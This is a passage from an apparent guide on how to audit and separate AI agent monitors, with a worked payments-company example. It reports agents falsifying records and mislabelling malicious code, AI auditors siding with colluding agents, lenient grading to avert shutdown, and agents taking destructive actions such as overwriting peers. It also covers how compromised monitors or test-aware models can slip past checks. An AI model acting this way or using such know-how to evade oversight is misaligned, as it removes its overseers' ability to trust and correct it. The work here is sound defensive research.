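Making agents suspicious of each other can also help, but it may make them less cooperative. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), the most effective method gave each agent a false memory of refusing a harmful instruction and warning the others. This raised the share of simulated runs that avoided the harmful outcome from 76.7% to 90%. On some of the models, all now old, the agents best protected against harmful instructions also tended to refuse more requests that were unusual but harmless.

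The table sets out each route with the separation that blocks it.

| What the agents share | How both can fail | Separation that helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same weaknesses; one update or altered file changes both | Models from different developers, or updates to one checker at a time | A second supplier, or an older model kept in service; repeated tests |
| Prompt | Neither looks for a hazard the prompt omits | Instructions written by different people from separate lists of hazards | Two documents to maintain; false alarms if they drift apart |
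| Input | Hostile or wrong text reaches both | Structured fields and an independent record; filters | Lost context; delay and false alarms from filters |
| Logs | A false record misleads both | A separate recorder that the agent cannot edit | An extra step for each action; payments depend on the recorder |
| Memory | A false note lasts for months in both | Separate memories, or a reset after each run | The verifier has to relearn genuine exceptions |
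| Credentials | One agent can disable or reconfigure the other | Role-limited accounts enforced outside the prompt; read-only monitoring | Permissions to maintain; a separate responder to do the blocking |
| Each other's work and verdicts | Copied cheating; leniency towards work that another check has passed | Fresh contexts, hidden verdicts and rejected work kept out of view | Less cooperation, and useful findings may not reach the other checker |

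## How a verifier can audit a detector

Keeping the detector and verifier separate makes it less likely that one fault disables both, but the company still has to notice when the detector stops working. The verifier can check for this in four steps. It confirms that the detector is running the approved model, prompt and code, then slips seeded tests into the detector's work. It also re-examines a random sample of the actions the detector cleared. When the two disagree, the verifier looks for evidence that comes from neither of them.

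### Confirming what is running

The verifier can check the detector's prompt and code by comparing their cryptographic fingerprints with those of the approved versions. The fingerprints have to come from something the detector can't influence, because a compromised detector could report the approved fingerprints instead of its own.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) get the fingerprint from hardware. They run a guardrail (a checker that screens an agent's messages and actions) in a sealed part of a cloud server, and the server computes the program's fingerprint as it loads. For each response, the server signs a statement containing that fingerprint and a hash of the agent's input and output. Anyone with the guardrail's published code can compute the expected fingerprint and check the signature.

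When Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed statement, or the agent's response, verification failed every time. The sealed environment made the programs 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one. They warn that the signature doesn't prove safety, because a guardrail can run exactly as published and still make mistakes, and one of the two guardrails they used caught only 54% of unsafe messages.

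That guardrail also sent its text to a model on another company's servers. The signed statement therefore showed which model the program had requested, but not whether that model produced the response. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference version.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) describes a way to test a provider from outside. The auditor sends 250 requests using five prompts and compares the spread of answers with that of answers recorded earlier from the genuine model. The test had high detection rates across 240 pairings in which one model replaced another. Its threshold was meant to flag an honest provider 5% of the time, so a company that ran it daily would wrongly accuse an honest provider about 18 times a year. The company should repeat a failed test before acting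 on it.

*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider is harder to catch when it switches models on only a small share of requests. An honest provider can also look dishonest if it changes a setting, such as how much randomness goes into the answers.

### How many seeded tests to run

Suppose the right model is running, but a fault suppresses 10% of its alarms. When the verifier plants a fraud that the detector ought to catch, the alarm still arrives 90% of the time. The chance that n planted frauds all raise alarms is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is 29. So 29 seeded tests have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. For a fault that affects a share p of cases, the number needed is:

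n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

| How often the fault shows | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 30,000 | about 90,000 |

The figure of 29 assumes that an uncompromised detector would catch every planted fraud. If it normally misses 20% of frauds, a single miss doesn't show that it has been compromised. Suppressing a tenth of its alarms would raise its miss rate from 20% to 28%, and it takes about 300 tests to tell those two rates apart reliably. The company can avoid needing so many tests by planting only frauds that the approved version catches every time. Those tests would reveal suppressed alarms, but not whether the detector can catch difficult frauds.

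The tests also need harmless cases, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every planted fraud. In August 2026, a developer of monitoring software described a rule that raised an alarm when an agent took on administrator rights. On a set of matched pairs, the rule flagged 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones, but it would have looked useful if the tests had included only harmful sessions.

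The same developer had built a mechanism to catch agents that spread a risky action over several sessions. It passed all 24 of its tests but could never have raised an alarm, because the risk an agent could carry over from earlier sessions was capped at 0.10 and an alarm required 0.12. The tests had checked the program's arithmetic, which was correct. A seeded test should therefore plant a fraud and check that the resulting alarm arrives.

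Some systems also test the checker on every input. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system that uses a language model to score inputs for safety. Before the model scores an input, two quick probes test whether the input can make the model abandon its instructions or reveal a random code. If either happens, the system rejects the input. If the probes fail to run, the system treats the result as inconclusive and alerts the operator only after three failures in a row.

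### Re-examining what the detector cleared

Seeded tests cover only frauds that somebody thought of. To find others, the verifier has to re-examine actions that the detector cleared. If one cleared action in 1,000 is compromised, a random sample needs about 3,000 actions for a 95% chance of including a compromised one. The payments agent produces that many in about three days.

A company that re-examined only 50 cleared payments a day would need two months to have a 95% chance of discovering the fault, and about 60 fraudulent payments would go out in that time. If 5% of payments are sampled at random, each fraud has a 5% chance of being included, so discovery takes 20 frauds on average and becomes 95% likely only after 59. A more frequent fault would be discovered sooner, but after just as many frauds. That number depends on the share of frauds that the sample covers. If nearly all frauds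 involve a new account number, re-examining every payment to a new account would reveal the fault after far fewer frauds than re-examining a random 5%.

These numbers hold only if the verifier recognises every fraud it sees. If it misses 20% of the frauds in the sample, it needs about 3,750 cases instead of 3,000. If its errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with the detector's, it catches only 40% of the frauds the detector missed and needs about 7,500 cases.

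When a detector has reviewed a payment, the verifier should work from the original invoice and the bank's own record of the transfer. The detector's summary might read "known supplier, amount matches" and would leave out anything the detector had overlooked. A verifier that reads only summaries can check whether the detector's account makes sense, but not whether the payment was legitimate.

Even raw records can't answer some questions. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the case of an assistant that may have revealed one customer's data to another. If it states a plausible delivery address, the transcript looks the same whether the address belongs to this customer or somebody else. Xu shows that any monitor reading a single transcript has a limit:

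best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × d

Here d measures how different the harmful and harmless transcripts look, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). At 0, even a perfect monitor can do no better than chance.

Xu then tested whether a second run would help. Models that predicted how the request would have gone with different customers' data in the system scored 50.4%, which is no better than guessing. When Xu reran the request and gave the models a rule for comparing the two runs, they scored 90.0%. The rule also mattered, since models that received the customer's true details but no instructions for comparing them averaged 68.2%.

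A verifier can check whether somebody has tampered with a detector by running the stored inputs through an approved copy and comparing the copy's verdicts with the detector's original ones. Two untouched copies of a language model will sometimes disagree, so the company first has to measure how often that happens. The comparison won't reveal the detector's ordinary misses, because the copy will share its blind spots.

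### A detector that fails on one pattern

A detector can pass both the seeded tests and the random sample if it fails only on one pattern. Suppose an attacker has altered it to clear every payment to one account, and no seeded test uses that account. The detector could then pass all the seeded tests, whether there were 29 or 29,000. If one such payment goes out each month among about 30,000 actions, a verifier who checks a random 5% of actions would need almost five years for a 95% chance of including one.

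Fingerprints would reveal the alteration if it were in the prompt, the code or the model weights. They would not help if the approved model had learned the exception during training, and an approved copy would clear the same payments. The best protection is probably a fixed rule that compares every payment with the supplier accounts on file, because the rule doesn't depend on a sample or on knowing the attacker's pattern.

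A detector could also recognise tests and work properly only during them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that found internal signs of models recognising a test in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and 16% of another evaluation, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Seeded tests should therefore closely resemble real work, for example by using a genuine past invoice with only the account number changed.

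A company can check whether its tests are too obvious by adapting the method of *EvalDetectBench* (2026). In that benchmark, a model has to classify 746 transcripts as coming from either evaluations or real use. If the detector's model can tell the seeded invoices from real ones, the tests need to be more realistic.

### Evidence from outside both checkers

When the verifier objects to a payment that the detector cleared, either could be wrong. Asking a third model to read the same email won't help much in deciding which, because, as *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues, monitors that read the same document may amount to one monitor counted several times. A better check is to phone the supplier on a number already on file.

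Xu learned this from a flaw in an earlier version of the benchmark. Two leading models had certified all 40 of its scenarios as fair. But a simple count showed that in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the value from the wrong customer was the larger or later one, so a monitor could do well without detecting a leak. An imbalance that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000 if neither order were favoured. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

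### What an alarm is worth when compromise is rare

An audit should also estimate how often the detector's alarms are right, which depends heavily on how rare real compromises are. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with various models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found these runs by scanning all the transcripts automatically and having experts analyse them.

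Suppose a detector had flagged all 10 of those runs and 48.8% of the other 112. It would have raised about 55 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would have been real.

The developer with the 24 passing tests found that the monitor flagged 48.8% of harmless sessions and only 50.0% of harmful ones. At those rates, about 8% of its alarms on AISI's runs would be real. Since 8% of all the runs were harmful, an alarm would barely change the probability that a run was harmful.

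The developer then stopped the worst rules from blocking sessions on their own. This cut the false alarm rate to 4.7%, but it also cut the catch rate to 9.1%. An audit that measured only false alarms would have shown a large improvement, even though the monitor now missed about nine in ten harmful sessions.

### How METR audited 1,300 transcripts

METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, published in August 2026, shows how hard an audit becomes when nobody can read the records in full. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the transcripts were together as long as about 10,000 novels.

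The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. Most or all of the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query.

METR describes several mistakes the AI analysts made. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

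In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analyst, running on the same model, to review the case. It made the error worse by suggesting that the first analyst might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change. Those agents were taking part in the same misconduct.

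The investigators did not catch any analyst lying, but they doubted they would have noticed. They checked some conclusions by reading excerpts themselves, which was hard because short passages made little sense without context. They also compared the analysts' work with facts from other sources.

One check tested whether the transcripts were complete. During the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They drew 100 random messages between agents and asked an analyst to trace each one to its author. Of the 15 messages related to the attack under investigation, the analyst could trace only 3. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

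OpenAI then provided a much larger set, and the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. The analyst found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of 6 more. One failure in 100 gives 95% confidence that the agents in the transcripts wrote at least 95% of all the messages, provided the analyst traced the other 99 correctly.

The second check was on timing. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the analysts estimated it from clues such as dates on an agent's screen. OpenAI looked up the true times of 20 actions. Times the analysts read directly from the transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and those they estimated in between were accurate to within a few minutes. This is the kind of outside evidence a verifier needs, though it came from the company under investigation.

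The falsified records were harder to find. Before the third visit, the investigators ran a general search for deception, which missed them. A later search specifically for falsified records found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but missed several cases the investigators already knew about. Those cases tested the search as deliberately seeded ones would have, and they show that 96 is probably too low. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, and METR can't rule out subtler ones.

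The natural alternative was to read a random sample by hand. If 7% of transcripts contain a falsification, a random sample of 42 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But 42 transcripts of average length are as long as about 320 novels, and the reader would still have to recognise the falsification. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but that an investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in six days.

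Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how often AI auditors make mistakes on transcripts that people had labelled. The auditors included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases of agents deliberately performing badly. They conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for catching every instance.

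The estimate requires a correction for the auditor's errors:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the auditor catches 80% of compromised payments and flags 5% of legitimate ones. If it flags 5.75% of all payments, the true rate of compromise is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. When compromise is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate greatly distorts this estimate. If the auditor flags 6% of legitimate payments but the company assumes 5%, the company will estimate a rate of 2.3%, more than double the true rate. An AI auditor would therefore give a poor estimate for the payments agent unless the company had measured the auditor's false alarm rate on several thousand legitimate payments.

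### Why a detector can't find its own blind spot

It would be simpler to ask the detector what it is missing. In October 2026, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved that an observer cannot find its blind spots from its own perceptions. Let P(s) be what the observer perceives when it receives an input s. Its verdict, its confidence and its description of its own weaknesses are all calculated from what it perceives, so each is some function g of P(s). If two inputs look identical to it, then P(s₁) = P(s₂), and therefore:

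g(P(s₁)) = g(P(s₂))

For example, suppose a supplier sends a letter announcing a new bank account, and a fraudster sends one that looks the same to the detector. The detector must give both letters the same verdict, and the same answer if the company asks whether it might be overlooking something. Only something that can tell the letters apart can reveal the blind spot.

The proof covers inputs that the observer receives one at a time. If the observer receives both together, they form a new input, and it might then detect a difference between them.

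The result is also limited by Mahran's broad definition of telling two inputs apart, which only requires that a system can respond to them differently in some way, even by copying them out. A language model that can copy an invoice can tell it from almost any other invoice in this sense, but may still not realise which one is forged. Many of the misses researchers have measured are probably of this kind, and the theorem doesn't rule out a model finding them itself, as Tsui's models often did after a one-word prompt.

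The theorem applies most directly when the detector can't see the deciding fact, in which case more reasoning about the letter won't help. Mahran also proves that adding a monitor lets a group make finer distinctions only if the new monitor can tell apart two inputs that no existing member can tell apart. A monitor with access to the supplier's record could do that for the two letters.

Mahran also has a result about systems that control one source of evidence about themselves, such as their own explanations. If the auditor compares all the sources and the system can't influence the others, the system can hide only differences that don't show up in those other sources. A detector's explanations are therefore worth checking against a log the detector can't write to, but asking it for a longer explanation adds no independent evidence.

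### Who audits the verifier

The verifier has blind spots too, and so does anything that audits it. Mahran writes that this regress "has no privileged end point", because people and models can judge only what they perceive.

Adding more levels of checking soon stops being useful. Suppose the detector and the verifier each have an independent 1% chance of failing unnoticed in a given month, and a shared fault has a 0.1% chance of disabling every checker at once. The chance that both fail is then about 0.11%. A third level with the same weaknesses would reduce it only to about 0.10%, while halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce it to about 0.06%. The company would therefore do better to make the verifier more independent than to add another auditor of the same kind.

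**Mutual checks** are the cheapest arrangement because the company needs no third agent. The detector and the verifier plant seeded tests for each other, which would reveal if one of them had crashed or become much weaker. But if each reports that the other is failing, the reports don't show which is right, so a separate program with the correct answers has to decide. Mutual checks also give each agent influence over whether the other stays in service, and models have graded other agents too generously when a low grade would lead to a shutdown. If the same fault affects both agents, each may pass the other.

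**Rotating verifiers** limits how long a compromised verifier can protect a compromised detector. Suppose one of five verifiers is compromised and the other four each recognise a faulty detector 80% of the time. If the company chooses one verifier permanently, there is a 20% chance that it picks the compromised one, and the fault could stay hidden indefinitely. If it picks one at random for each audit, the chance of missing the fault is 36% in one audit (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) and 0.6% in five audits in a row.

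Rotation makes a lasting failure unlikely, but short failures become more frequent because the compromised verifier will eventually be used. Rotation does little if all five verifiers share a weakness, and the company would have to test and maintain all of them.

With **a human end point**, a person checks the verifier and no agent checks the person. Mahran's proof still applies, and people can be poor checkers, as Anthropic's paid testers were. However, a person outside AISI recognised and rejected the most serious piece of malicious code that an agent submitted during AISI's tests. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

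The person should spend their time on a few cases with good evidence rather than on a stream of approval requests. Re-examining 50 payments a day at five minutes each would take more than four hours. It could take much less time to plant 29 frauds a month for the verifier to judge and to phone the supplier whenever the two checkers disagree about an account. The person should also choose some of the tests and keep the answers where neither agent can read them, because a compromised verifier could otherwise prepare for its own audit.

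## Who may act on an alarm

An audit can show that a detector works, but a responder has to act on the detector's alarm to stop a payment. An attacker who controls the responder can misuse that power.

### Why detectors usually can't act

Suppose the payments company lets its detector freeze any agent it suspects. An attacker who takes over the detector could suppress its alarms while fraudulent payments go out. The attacker could also make it freeze uncompromised agents, including the payments agent, which would stop payments to suppliers.

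Separating detection from action limits the harm from false accusations. The detector can only send alarms, and the responder acts only on those the verifier has confirmed, so a detector that accuses every agent wastes the verifier's time but shuts nothing down. Separation doesn't help when the detector stays silent, because the responder never receives an alarm. The company needs seeded tests and samples of cleared payments to discover that failure.

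Separation also adds parts that can break. If the detector, verifier and responder each work 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three work together only about 97% of the time. For the other 3%, the company has to decide whether the system should stop (fail closed) or carry on (fail open) when a check doesn't return a result.

Failing open, which means letting actions through while the checker is down, is much riskier if an attacker can cause the outage. With 10 compromised actions a day and a checker that is down 1% of the time, random outages would let only one compromised action through unchecked every ten days. But an attacker who can overload the checker can choose when the outage happens, and then all the fraudulent payments could go unchecked.

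### A defender that overwrites its neighbour

In *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Mancini and colleagues (2018) designed software agents to protect computers on NATO's military vehicles. Each agent has to detect, decide and act mostly by itself, because the enemy may jam communications and soldiers on board may lack the time or skill to fight malware.

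A later release of the architecture includes an imagined scenario that De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott wrote in 2019, with timings that are only illustrative. A defender called Blue-17 detects probable malware on its device within a fraction of a second. It asks the command node for instructions and then asks two peers, Blue-19 and Blue-23. After ten seconds without an answer, it acts alone. Because it isn't confident in its detection, it moves the malware into a decoy environment and observes it there.

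At 23 seconds, a late reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised. Five seconds later it quarantines Blue-23, then overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself.

Blue-17 therefore takes a more drastic step against its peer than against the malware, and on weak evidence. Interference could have damaged the message, or an attacker could have sent it in Blue-23's name. The test could also miss a real compromise, because a compromised Blue-23 might still have its key and sign its messages correctly. Overwriting Blue-23 may destroy the evidence of what happened to it. The scenario also breaks the architecture's own rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides.

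A single agent, Blue-17, is the detector, the verifier and the responder. A compromised Blue-17 could overwrite healthy peers with copies of itself. The receiving device requires cryptographic authentication before it accepts a copy, but Blue-17 has the credentials. The command node and the peers could act as verifiers, but when they time out, Blue-17 proceeds without them.

De Lucia and colleagues discuss two possible limits on an agent. It could defer to a human analyst when its confidence is low or moderate, or it could need approval from several other devices before it copies itself. Both limits depend on communications, which the enemy is jamming. Kott and colleagues accept that an agent may break a friendly computer, because doing nothing could lead to deaths. The payments company has less reason to accept that risk, since most suppliers can wait a day for their money.

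### A classifier that blocks directly

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges actions based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and can block them without confirmation from a separate verifier. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

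These limits restrain a classifier that blocks too many actions. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic measured for the two-pass classifier, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. A session that reaches the limit sooner probably has a misbehaving agent or a classifier that repeatedly misinterprets the task. But a compromised classifier that approved everything would never reach either limit, because only blocks count, and the user would see only fewer interruptions.

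The limits also restrict how often a compromised agent can retry. In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands. If an agent tried three different dangerous commands and the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 30% (1 − 0.89³). If the classifier always missed either all three or none, the chance would stay at 11%.

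After the third block, a person decides. People caught only 13.6% of the commands in that comparison, but someone who has just seen three blocks has more reason to look closely than the testers had. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they pay more attention to some decisions than to others.

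The classifier is designed never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve the action, but the classifier's verdicts would have no effect if an attacker took over the program that enforces them.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what happens if the classifier crashes or times out. Returning to manual approval would match the rule for repeated blocks. Letting actions through would leave the user with no check in a mode where they expect one.

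### A gate that runs only signed changes

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, the models that vote on a change have no power to carry it out and no connection to the systems they are judging. Only the separate gate can change those systems, and it does so only if the panel's signed votes amount to an approval. Otherwise, the agent that proposed the change receives an error message, and the system logs the rejection for an administrator.

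A compromised checker can't approve a change alone, though one in a critical role might be able to veto legitimate changes. A compromised vote-counting program can't substitute a more lenient panel, because the gate reruns the panel selection, but it could stop legitimate work by withholding approvals.

The design assumes that nobody compromises the gate, because an attacker who did could carry out any change, whatever the panel had decided. That assumption is more reasonable for the gate than for a language model, because the gate follows fixed rules. But the gate can't detect a bad decision, so if an attacker's text fools enough of the panel, the signatures will be valid and the gate will carry out the change.

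The system fails closed, making no change if too few votes arrive or if it can't assemble a suitable panel. Each call to a checker times out after 20 seconds.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. If a proposed change would repair a failing database or remove an intruder's access, a stalled panel would prolong the damage. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* therefore calls for an emergency override under human control, with strong authentication, a log, a limit on how often people can use it and a review afterwards. The override is another way to bypass the panel, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the gate.

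### Agents that contain other agents

Microsoft's new controls, announced on October 19 in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), respond to a suspicious agent in steps. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that each agent has a risk score, which rises when its behaviour departs from what its user or company intended. As the score rises, the agent might first be limited to read access. The system can hold its higher-impact actions until a person approves them, and at the highest scores it isolates or stops the agent.

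A change in the risk score also prompts Microsoft's Guardian Agents to investigate. They can recommend containment or apply it themselves, while people set the policy and approval rules. The score that detects a possible compromise is therefore separate from the agent that investigates it, but the same agent can both verify the alarm and respond to it.

If an attacker kept a compromised agent's score low, the Guardian Agents might never investigate. Microsoft's permission limits would still restrict the damage, because they give an agent only the access a task needs, only while the task lasts, and never more than the person it works for has. If the attacker raised a healthy agent's score, that agent could lose its access or be stopped. A compromised Guardian Agent could also clear a compromised agent or contain a healthy one. A company could reduce the risk of containing a healthy agent by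 requiring a person to approve the most severe steps.

The monitoring runs outside the container that holds the working agent, so a compromised agent can't switch it off. But the score uses signals from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools, and Microsoft also supplies the access controls and the Guardian Agents. One fault or break-in at Microsoft could therefore affect all of them.

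Riley's report doesn't cover what happens if the score stops updating. If the system kept using the last score, an agent that had looked safe before the outage would keep its access, so the system would fail open. Treating an outdated score as high would be safer, but an outage could then stop every agent in the company.

### Acting on either alarm or on both

A company with two checkers has to decide whether to act when only one raises an alarm. Suppose each checker misses 20% of compromised actions and flags 5% of legitimate ones, and a payments agent takes 10 compromised and 990 legitimate actions a day.

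If the checkers' errors are independent and the responder acts when either checker raises an alarm, 4% of compromised actions get through, as in the earlier example with the same miss rate. The responder also stops 9.75% of legitimate actions (1 − 0.95²), because one false alarm is enough to stop an action. If the responder acts only when both checkers raise an alarm, it stops 0.25% of legitimate actions (0.05 × 0.05) but misses 36% of compromised ones (1 − 0.8²).

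| Errors | Responder acts on | Compromised actions missed | Legitimate actions stopped | Missed per day | Wrongly stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Either alarm | 4% | 9.75% | 0.4 | 97 |
| Independent | Both alarms | 36% | 0.25% | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Fully shared | Either or both | 20% | 5% | 2 | 50 |

If two checkers make all the same errors, they always agree, so a second checker adds nothing, whether the company acts when either one raises an alarm or only when both do. If their errors are independent, acting on either alarm means fewer misses but more false alarms than with a single checker, while requiring both means fewer false alarms but more misses.

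Acting when either alarm fires, rather than only when both do, stops 3.2 more compromised actions a day and 94 more legitimate ones, or about 29 legitimate actions for each extra compromised one. This is worthwhile if the action is an $88,000 payment and stopping it means a five-minute delay, but not if the response is to shut the agent down, because that would happen about 100 times a day.

The company could hold the payment for a person to review when one checker raises an alarm, and cut the agent off only when both do. If the checkers' errors are independent, the person would receive about 97 held payments a day, of which 3 would be compromised. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about eight hours. If the person recognised every fraud, only 0.4 compromised actions a day would get through.

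A careless reviewer would undo most of this. If the person caught only 13.6% of the frauds, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, about 3.2 a day would get through, more than with a single checker that blocks whatever it flags. If the checkers made all the same errors, they would never disagree, so the person would have nothing to review and 2 compromised actions a day would get through.

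### Pausing before doing anything permanent

A human decision takes far longer than an automatic one. The panels in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* usually took a few seconds. The paper did not measure human response times, but it assumes that a person on call would typically take 12 minutes, and more than 45 minutes in one case out of twenty.

A supplier won't notice a 12-minute delay, but an agent that is leaking customer data could finish in seconds. The responder can handle both cases by pausing the agent immediately and letting a person decide what to do next. If the alarm was false, the company can release the payment and restart the agent, having lost only some time.

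Pausing an agent cannot undo an irreversible action. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Irreversible actions like these need a check beforehand, even if it slows the agent down, while the company can check easily reversed actions afterwards.

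Pausing an agent can also cause harm. If the responder stops the payments agent halfway through a batch, some suppliers will have been paid, but the accounts will list the whole batch as unpaid. Restricting the agent to read-only access prevents it from paying a fraudster, but it can still read confidential invoices. If an attacker can trigger pauses at will, repeated false alarms could keep the agent out of service almost as effectively as a shutdown.

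The company also has to decide how a pause ends. If it expires after an hour without a decision, the system resumes without review whenever the person is asleep. If only a person can end it, one false alarm on a Friday night could stop payments until Monday. The company could hold payments to new accounts until a person decides, and let payments to established accounts resume under a low limit.

### What official guidance asks for

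The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, have published joint guidance on AI agents. It recommends separating duties between agents, for example by having one read information and another act. It also recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that those running in isolated areas have no write access to the logs.

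The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The list of actions that may need it includes system resets and the deletion of critical records. Overwriting another agent would probably belong on that list, so Blue-17's response to Blue-23 would be hard to reconcile with this advice.

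The agencies accept automatic responses that limit what an agent can do. The guidance recommends cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, using monitoring that can trigger a pause, and having ways to return to an earlier, known-good version. This is close to Microsoft's approach, which removes an agent's write access before taking more drastic action.

An agent that is uncertain should by default stop and refer the matter to a person. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want systems to keep some functions running when others fail. A payments company could do both by holding the payments it can't check while the agent keeps matching invoices to orders.

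The agencies go further than any of the four designs by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can send $88,000 to a new account would probably not qualify, however good its checkers are. One of the agencies' examples is a procurement agent with too much access. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can approve payments without raising an alarm, and the logs look legitimate because the actions ran under a trusted identity.

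The guidance also recommends several independent monitoring systems, but it doesn't define independence or set a limit on how often the monitors may make the same mistake. Two approvals from copies of one model, given the same prompt and email, would still count as approval by several agents.
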